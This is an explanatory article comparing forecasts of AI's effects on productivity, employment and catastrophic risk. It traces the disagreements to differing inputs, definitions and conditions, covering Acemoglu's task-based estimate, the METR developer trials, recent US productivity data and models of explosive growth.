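# Competing forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, productivity and catastrophic risk, and why experts disagree

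## What is forecast and who makes the forecasts

Economists, AI researchers, company executives and specialist forecasters estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic output, employment and humanity's safety over the coming years or decades. Some calculate a figure from a model of the economy, while many give a personal judgement in a survey or an interview.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest is from GATE, a model of automation that researchers at the institute Epoch AI built. Twelve of the estimates are below 3 points, and the range is so wide because of two models in which AI takes over most or all human work. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he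 does not personally expect 30 percent growth over the next ten years, so its figure is not quite a prediction. Two of his co-authors, Potlogea and Ho (2025), see no sign in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the two sides of the debate are converging.

Probabilities of catastrophe vary about as much. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with laboratory staff. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a summary of a survey from mid-2026, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different events and dates, and only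 the second is conditional on slow progress.

### Economic outcomes

Most of the economic forecasts concern one of five quantities:

- Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage change after inflation.
- Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker.
- Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings, software and so on. It is the usual measure of technical progress in an economy.
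- The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.
- The unemployment rate is the share of that labour force without a job.

The same forecast can look larger when stated as labour productivity growth than as TFP growth. When TFP rises, firms usually find it worthwhile to buy more equipment, which raises output per worker further. In the textbook model, output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, about one third. Labour productivity then grows at the rate of TFP growth plus α times the growth of capital per worker. If capital keeps pace with output, this equals TFP growth divided by (1 − α), or roughly 1.5 times TFP growth. Estimates by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, fit this well. Cunningham records that they put AI's contribution in the United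 States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. If the 0.9 were compared with another economist's TFP figure, part of the difference would come from the measures used.

A large loss of jobs can also show up in unemployment but barely in participation, or the reverse. Suppose that of 100 adults, 62 are in the labour force and 3 of those have no job, so unemployment is 3/62, or 4.8 percent. Then five people lose their jobs to AI. If all five look for new work, unemployment rises to 8/62, about 13 percent, and participation stays at 62 percent. If all five give up looking, participation falls to 57 percent and unemployment rises only to 3/57, or 5.3 percent. The difference matters because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years, whereas *Forecasting the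 Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) leads with participation when it reports what economists expect.

### Levels and growth rates

A one-time rise in the level of output and a permanent rise in its growth rate have similar effects at first, but later diverge. Suppose an economy produces 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. In one case, AI gradually makes the economy 10 percent more productive over ten years, and growth then returns to 2 percent. In the other, AI raises growth to 3 percent permanently.

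| Output, starting from 100 | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 122 | 181 | 269 |
| Level 10 percent higher | 134 | 199 | 296 |
| Growth 1 point higher for good | 134 | 243 | 438 |

At year ten, nobody could use GDP alone to tell the two cases apart, because the one-off gain also adds nearly 1 percentage point a year to growth over the decade. Forecasters often quote the gain that way, so a forecast that "AI will add a point a year over the next decade" leaves open what happens afterwards, which is most of what matters in the long run.

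Some published forecasts have AI raising the level of output, and others also have it raising the growth rate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make US GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035, nearly 3 percent larger by 2055 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075, with the gain gradually leveling off. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek sketched a scenario with both effects. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that their work is about 60 percent of the economy, which raises the level of output by 18 percent. It also assumes that faster innovation permanently adds a percentage point to annual growth. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

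These forecasts are easy to compare incorrectly. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports a 25-fold difference between 0.71 percent, from an early version of Acemoglu's estimate, and 18 percent growth in one of Korinek's scenarios. But the 0.71 percent is a total over ten years, while the 18 percent is growth per year. On a yearly basis the gap is about 250-fold, and even that comparison is inexact because Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and Korinek's is for GDP.

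Small differences in annual growth amount to large sums. In the OECD's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 1.3 percentage points a year, which would be worth $416 billion after one year in a US economy of $32 trillion, according to a calculation on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). The difference compounds over decades. US GDP would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 if it grew by 2.5 percent a year, and $54.7 trillion if it grew by 3.5 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study by Karger and colleagues.

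### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which AI systems hold all power forever and the surviving people have no say. "Catastrophe" alone has no standard definition, and researchers set their own threshold for it in each study.

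Studies set very different thresholds for an AI catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Their 272 experts counted as catastrophic any harm above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming no new safety measures, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that threshold within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counted an event as catastrophic only if more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end, which is over 800 million deaths at the present world population. That panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance of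 a lesser "harm event" by 2050. A harm event means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, about the same financial loss that the Delphi study counted as catastrophic.

Even within one study, the harms covered by a definition may differ in severity. Saeri and colleagues put both mass deaths and a permanent authoritarian regime at the top of their scale, but concede that such a regime might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

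AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks instead about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in its latest round was 10 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Nobody can convert that figure into a probability of mass death, because permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone, and a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could leave the rest to recover. The only certain ordering is that extinction, as one form of existential catastrophe, cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe over the same period.

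The period a forecast covers also matters, and it is easily lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) paraphrases Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as giving a chance above 10 percent of extinction "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the article uses "this decade", which would leave three or four years instead of ten.

### Three questions inside one number

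Most forecasts mix answers to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do (capability), how fast people and firms will adopt them (diffusion), and what effects that use will have.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI could do or speed up tasks that make up 40 percent of the economy's costs. Economists call this share exposure, and it counts the tasks whether or not anyone uses AI for them. If firms use AI for a quarter of those tasks and save 30 percent of the cost of each, the total saving is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 3 percent. Somebody who forecasts 6 percent may think that AI can do twice as much, that firms will adopt it twice as widely, or that it saves twice as much per task. Each of these assumptions leads to the same forecast, but testing each one requires different evidence.

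Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, point out that some forecasters who seem to disagree may both be right. An AI researcher may predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, here roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. There is a precedent for such a lag, since American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same for AI, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The warning is fair, although opening an account takes much less work than reorganising a factory.

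Answers can differ even when the questions are only about capability. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Sarma and colleagues, discussing a similar gap in an earlier round, treat the later date as including economic deployment. But Portfolio describes both questions as being about what machines could do, and AI Impacts says that wording has some effect but that it is otherwise unclear why the gap is so large.

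### Conditional forecasts, medians, base rates and calibration

A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event or scenario occurs, which separates the question of what would follow from the question of whether it will happen. An unconditional forecast is a person's overall estimate, with every scenario weighted by its probability. Karger and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts of growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, a probability for each scenario, and an unconditional forecast.

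Quoting a conditional forecast without its condition can mislead badly. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 10 percent if progress by 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If rapid progress has a 20 percent chance and anything else counts as slow, these figures imply an overall probability of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional forecast, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to build superhuman AI.

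Surveys usually report the median, the answer with half the respondents above it and half below. A few extremely high answers hardly change the median but can raise the average considerably. On the AI Impacts question, the average was 18 percent and the median was 10. However, the median doesn't show how widely answers vary. Ten people who all answer 10 percent can have the same median as ten people whose answers range from 0 to 90 percent.

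Many forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Several economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so before. Such forecasts depend heavily on which past events are used for comparison. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it resembles American computing around 2000. There are no past cases of human extinction from which to calculate a base rate.

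A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about one in ten events given a 10 percent chance occurs. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for AGI or extinction. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

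### Who makes the forecasts

Economists know how earlier technologies spread and what slowed them. When they explained their forecasts to Karger and colleagues, they cited the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Few of them build AI systems, and they rely on others for a view of how AI will develop. They have less money at stake than AI companies do, but their profession rewards models fitted to past data, which may incline them to forecast effects that resemble past ones.

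AI researchers know how the systems work and where they fail, and they usually forecast capabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that understanding AI is not the same as being skilled at forecasting, and that people who enter a field may be unusually optimistic about its potential. Researchers, including those who study AI's dangers, also gain funding and standing when the public thinks AI is important. Published surveys may miss the best-informed researchers. AI Impacts, for example, finds its respondents through academic publications, and the leading companies now publish less.

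Company leaders see unreleased systems and internal records of how much AI speeds up their own research. They also have the most to gain, since a bold forecast can attract investors and staff. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often those investing most, so their spending is not independent confirmation of those forecasts. The incentive behind warnings of disaster is harder to judge, because a warning advertises the product's power but also invites regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives express milder fears in public than in private. In an interview that SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her advice is sound, but people who stand to gain from a claim may still be right.

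Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. For the study by Karger and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute chose people who had finished in the top 2 percent of a US government tournament in a given year or had done very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. They are practised in using base rates and revising their estimates, but most have no inside knowledge of AI. Their reputations depend on accuracy, which gives them a strong incentive to be right. That incentive is weaker for questions about 2100, because few of today's forecasters will be alive when the answers are known. Nobody has yet shown whether their forecasting skill or AI researchers' technical knowledge matters more on such questions.

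The same forecaster can be both optimistic and pessimistic about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and concluded, in a passage quoted by IFLScience, that most put some weight on "both extremely good outcomes and extremely bad outcomes". A person can consistently think great prosperity is the most likely result and still give extinction a 10 percent chance. Benefit and harm can also occur together and fall on different people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while society grows richer than ever. In the main AGI scenario that Korinek modelled with Donghyun Suh, the economy grows by 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent.

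## Acemoglu's productivity estimate and the larger estimates

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers to get his forecast. Several of the larger forecasts use much the same method with different numbers, so much of the disagreement can be traced to particular inputs.

### Hulten's theorem

The method relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose trucking makes up 5 percent of an economy, and a better engine lets truckers move the same goods at 10 percent less cost. According to Hulten's theorem, TFP in the whole economy rises by the product of the two, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. The saving frees labour, fuel and machines worth 0.5 percent of GDP. If prices reflect what those resources are worth elsewhere, they will produce about that much elsewhere. Nobody needs to work out what each shop and factory does with its cheaper deliveries. When many activities improve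 at once, their contributions add up:

TFP gain = sum of (share of GDP × proportional cost saving) over all the activities that improve

The theorem is exact only for small changes in an economy with well-functioning markets. If an activity becomes very cheap, people may spend a much smaller or larger share of their income on it, and an estimate based on the old share will then be wrong. The formula also leaves out activities that don't exist yet, because they have no share of GDP.

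### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the tasks that make up people's jobs. His inputs were these:

- Tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP are exposed to AI. This comes from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 assessed which tasks language models could help people do in much less time.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years. Maja Svanberg and colleagues calculated this share for computer vision, meaning software that interprets images.
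- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of a 14 percent gain among customer service staff and a 40 percent gain among professionals who used ChatGPT for writing.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks. AI doesn't reduce the rest, such as the cost of buildings and equipment.

The first two numbers imply that AI will affect tasks worth 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of GDP. The other two imply an average saving of 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent of the total cost of those tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. The gain was 0.71 percent in the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Nearly all the difference comes from the labour share, which was 57 percent in that draft.

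Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as an upper limit. The experiments behind the 27 percent saving involved tasks that are easy to learn, with a clear measure of success and many successful examples for an AI system to learn from. Other exposed tasks, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several unusual symptoms, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. He expects AI to save less on these, which lowers his forecast to under 0.53 percent. For example, the forecast would fall by about that much if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on the others.

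### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but chose different inputs from the same kinds of studies. The table gives the ten-year gain from putting each of their numbers into his calculation while leaving his other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
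| Share of GDP exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | 0.66% gain | 6.8% gain | |

No single change brings the estimate close to 6.8 percent. But the inputs multiply, so raising them by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 makes the result about ten times larger. Spread over ten years, 6.8 percent is 0.68 percentage points a year.

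The change in exposure matters most, and the evidence for it is rather weak. The 60 percent figure comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who measured exposure by the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks they contain. It isn't a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the GDP share would be similar. They also cite a task-based study from the International Labour Organization that put exposure in advanced countries at only 18.5 percent, slightly below the figure Acemoglu used.

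Their argument about profitability is stronger. Svanberg's 23 percent applies at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper in that time. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. Svanberg projects that at that rate, AI would be profitable for around half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. But these projections are for computer vision, and nobody has established that they apply to language models.

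Aghion and Bunel's saving per task is larger for two reasons. They counted the gain in customer service as 25 percent, the level it reached after a few months, and they included an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because he considered its single programming task too narrow.

Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is a baseline calculated from the inputs they find most reasonable. It uses a saving per task at the top of their range and an exposure near the top, so values in the middle would give a lower estimate.

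Aghion and Bunel base their other estimate, the comparison with electricity and computing, on how much labour productivity growth rose in each case. In Europe it rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, when factories were reorganising around electric motors. In the United States it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007. In both cases growth later fell below its original rate, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from AI in producing goods and services to be temporary as well.

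This method doesn't require guesses about exposure and adoption, but it attributes the whole acceleration in each period to the technology. It also relies on two technologies that are known to have raised productivity. The timing of the gains is uncertain too. Aghion and Bunel assume a lag of thirty years, as with electricity, and count it from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which puts the gains in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

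### The other estimates in the same unit

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated in 2023 that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks in the United States and raise annual labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. The ten years begin only once adoption is widespread, so they did not forecast growth for the ten years after 2023.

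For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic researchers had the company's AI model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations with users would have taken with and without its help. The typical time saving was about 80 percent. Using Hulten's theorem, the researchers estimated that current models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them over ten years. Anthropic later reduced this to roughly 1 point to allow for tasks on which Claude fails.

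The next table converts the main estimates to labour productivity. It multiplies estimates given only as TFP by the textbook factor of 1.5. For the Penn Wharton Budget Model's GDP forecast, it assumes that working hours stay the same.

| Estimate | As published | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, allowing for hard tasks | TFP up less than 0.53% in ten years | under 0.08 | under 0.8% higher |
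| Acemoglu, upper limit | TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.10 | 1% higher |
| Penn Wharton | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 | 1.5% higher |
| OECD, for the United States | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points | 0.4 to 0.9 | 4 to 9% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel, by analogy | labour productivity growth up 0.8 to 1.3 points | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8 to 14% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel, by tasks | TFP growth up 0.68 points | 1.0 | 11% higher |
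| Goldman Sachs | labour productivity growth up 1.5 points | 1.5 | 16% higher |
| Anthropic, first estimate | labour productivity growth up 1.8 points | 1.8 | 20% higher |

Aghion and Bunel's two methods agree more closely than they appear to in the paper, because the task-based estimate is for total factor productivity and the historical one is for labour productivity. When both are converted to the same measure, the task-based estimate falls within the historical range.

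Much of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about adoption. Goldman Sachs and Anthropic assume that firms will use AI widely, whereas Acemoglu assumes they will use it for only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Multiplying Anthropic's 1.8 points by that 23 percent would give about 0.4, at the bottom of the OECD's range. The forecasters may therefore disagree more about how many firms will find AI worth paying for than about how useful it is.

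Second-hand comparisons of these estimates can be unreliable. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a chart from an investment firm, lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the main result from either of their methods. Its figure for Penn Wharton, a peak contribution of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, does fit the GDP forecast in the table.

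### Evidence on savings per task

Most of the evidence on how much AI saves comes from experiments and staged rollouts, in which researchers compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a customer service firm as it gradually gave its staff a tool that suggested replies. In the programming experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues compared how quickly people with and without an AI tool finished a set task.

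Hulten's formula needs a cost saving, so using the productivity gains from these studies in its place overstates the benefit somewhat. A worker who handles 25 percent more customers per hour spends only 20 percent less time on each one, since 1/1.25 is 0.8. A bigger problem is that many of the tasks in these studies are short and easy to judge, while people's ordinary work often isn't.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested more realistic work in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source software projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking up big projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task.

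The economists METR asked expected AI to shorten the work by 39 percent, the AI experts expected 38 percent, and the developers themselves expected 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, according to METR (2026). After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating the speed-up from AI than that AI slows developers down. That seems right, since the slowdown was measured in 16 developers who knew their projects very well and used the tools of early 2025. But both groups of outside experts, and the developers judging their own work, thought AI sped the work up. This should lower confidence in any forecast that depends on estimates of time saved, including Anthropic's, which uses estimates made by the AI model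 itself.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

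METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably led more to decline. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take him twenty. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small.

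There were other difficulties, and the direction in which they bias the result is not always clear. Developers often worked on something else while their AI agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks because they had it. Finishing a task in half the time is a smaller gain if the developer would not have done it without AI.

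METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration", but adds that the trial method is now unreliable. The follow-up is good reason to stop citing the 19 percent slowdown as a description of current tools, but it doesn't supply a replacement for the 27 or 40 percent in the economists' formula. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. It plans to try other designs, such as shorter, more intensive experiments and tasks that the researchers choose.

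### New abilities, new tasks and research

Critics also object to what Acemoglu's formula leaves out. He lists four ways AI could raise productivity: it can take over tasks from people, help people do the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that his calculation covers only the first two.

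Acemoglu's estimate also takes AI's abilities largely as they were in 2023. Eloundou and colleagues assessed exposure to that year's language models, and more capable models will expose more tasks. The savings also change. Among METR's returning developers, AI's estimated effect went from a 19 percent slowdown to an 18 percent speed-up within about a year. Even if selection and chance account for part of the shift, a forecast that keeps the saving constant for ten years is hard to defend.

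Acemoglu replies that progress will increasingly have to come from the hard tasks. As AI takes over the easy ones, the average saving on the remaining tasks could fall even while the systems improve. His argument assumes that AI systems mostly need clear measures of success to learn a task. If they can learn without them, his estimates of 0.53 and 0.66 percent are both too low.

Acemoglu points out that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. That is a fair reason not to treat every addition to GDP as progress, but it doesn't justify leaving new tasks out of a GDP forecast, because firms that sell manipulative advertising still add to measured output.

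Acemoglu sets aside faster scientific research because he doesn't expect AI to transform science on a large scale within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out of their estimate, but they think it could raise growth permanently, so they describe 0.68 as a possible lower bound. They note that AI has already proposed several million new materials, which people still have to test in laboratories. They add that their estimate might instead be too high, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI requires and could keep out new firms that would otherwise innovate.

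This method can't produce a forecast of explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task profitably and reduced labour costs to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or less than 6 points a year, because labour makes up 57 percent of costs. A change that large is also far outside the range where Hulten's theorem is reliable. Economists who forecast growth of 20 or 30 percent a year therefore need a different mechanism, such as AI that does research or makes more AI workers.

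### US productivity since 2019

Official statistics show that American productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

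A single quarter's figure is weak evidence, partly because it can be revised. The BLS raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and the third-quarter figure may rise too. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department later raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

The acceleration since 2019 is 0.7 points a year, which is about what the OECD expects AI to add. But the period starts three years before ChatGPT was available, so AI can't explain all of the acceleration. Acemoglu's forecast is even harder to check, because nobody could detect an extra 0.1 point a year in figures that vary this much.

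Most economists who have looked for an effect of AI in the national figures have found little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

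Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks the pandemic caused the growth in US productivity. According to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his study, firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic because they feared they would be unable to rehire them. Once they stopped doing this, output could grow without much extra labour, and output per hour went up.

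Luck tested this in three ways. He split productivity growth into its sources and found that slower growth in labour input explained all of the acceleration, while technology's contribution to it was slightly negative. He also cited a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP that corrects for how intensively firms use workers and machines. It rose only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose 2.5 percent. Finally, he compared industries and found that those that had held on to more workers during the pandemic had larger productivity gains, while none of six measures of an industry's exposure to or use of AI had a statistically significant effect.

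These results are consistent with each other, and they make it unlikely that AI caused most of the acceleration. They are weaker evidence that AI contributed nothing, because single-year TFP estimates are volatile and a comparison of industries could easily miss an effect of one or two tenths of a percentage point while most firms barely use AI.

Two economists disagree about AI's effect on productivity in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jason Furman, who chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. That is less than a tenth of a point a year, although most of it presumably came after 2022. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD finds that neither TFP nor AI drove the growth of 2024 and 2025, and says TFP fell in 2026 as labour productivity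 slowed. He spoke in July, before the BLS raised its second-quarter figure and published a strong third-quarter one, so his claim about 2026 is now less certain.

Company data are also inconclusive. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked at the S&P 500 without its seven biggest technology companies and found flat profit margins and flat revenue per worker, according to The Indian Express' *Zero financial payoff outside tech*. Flat margins don't rule out some productivity gain, since competing firms may pass their savings on to customers. Executives are more positive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Given how badly the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, such statements are weak evidence of a real gain.

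Furman still expects labour productivity growth of around 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5. He thinks some firms are currently less productive because they have hired people to experiment with AI and haven't yet learned to use it. Most have hardly started, and perhaps 10 percent already see large gains. If the others caught up, productivity would rise even without better models. The small effect measured so far is compatible with both his forecast and Acemoglu's.

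In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, included a specific productivity gain from AI in its main projections for the first time, according to 虎嗅网. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the projected federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. If the entire recent acceleration in productivity were a temporary effect of the pandemic, the government would have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more.

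## Models of explosive growth and the argument from bottlenecks

Unlike Acemoglu's formula, the models that forecast growth of 20 or 30 percent a year assume that AI will take over nearly all work, including the research that improves AI. Economists often call growth explosive once it reaches about 30 percent a year, which doubles output in under three years. According to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1880, so it has doubled roughly every 35 years.

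### AI workers and AI researchers

In the textbook model, an economy can't keep growing just by adding machines. If capital's share of income is one third, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by 26 percent, while the cost of maintaining and replacing them doubles. If AI could do every job, firms could build workers as they now build machines. Doubling both would double output, and firms could keep repeating this.

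That alone would not make growth explosive. When capital does all the work,

growth rate = share of output invested × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation rate

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that capital is worth about 2.5 years of output, that a fifth of output is invested, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth would then be 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. If AI workers were so cheap that capital worth half a year's output could do the same work, growth would be 0.20/0.5 − 0.05, or 35 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires new ideas that make machines much cheaper or better.

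Growth economists describe research with an equation of this form:

dQ/dt = q × R^λ × Q^φ

- Q is the stock of ideas, and dQ/dt is how fast it grows.
- R is the research effort, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- q is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ is the percentage by which new ideas increase when research effort rises by 1 percent. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
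- φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if they make research easier, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first.

Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, taken from earlier research. With these values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces only a quarter as many new ideas. To keep the stock growing at 1 percent a year, research effort must grow by 3 percent a year, and the number of human researchers can't grow that fast forever.

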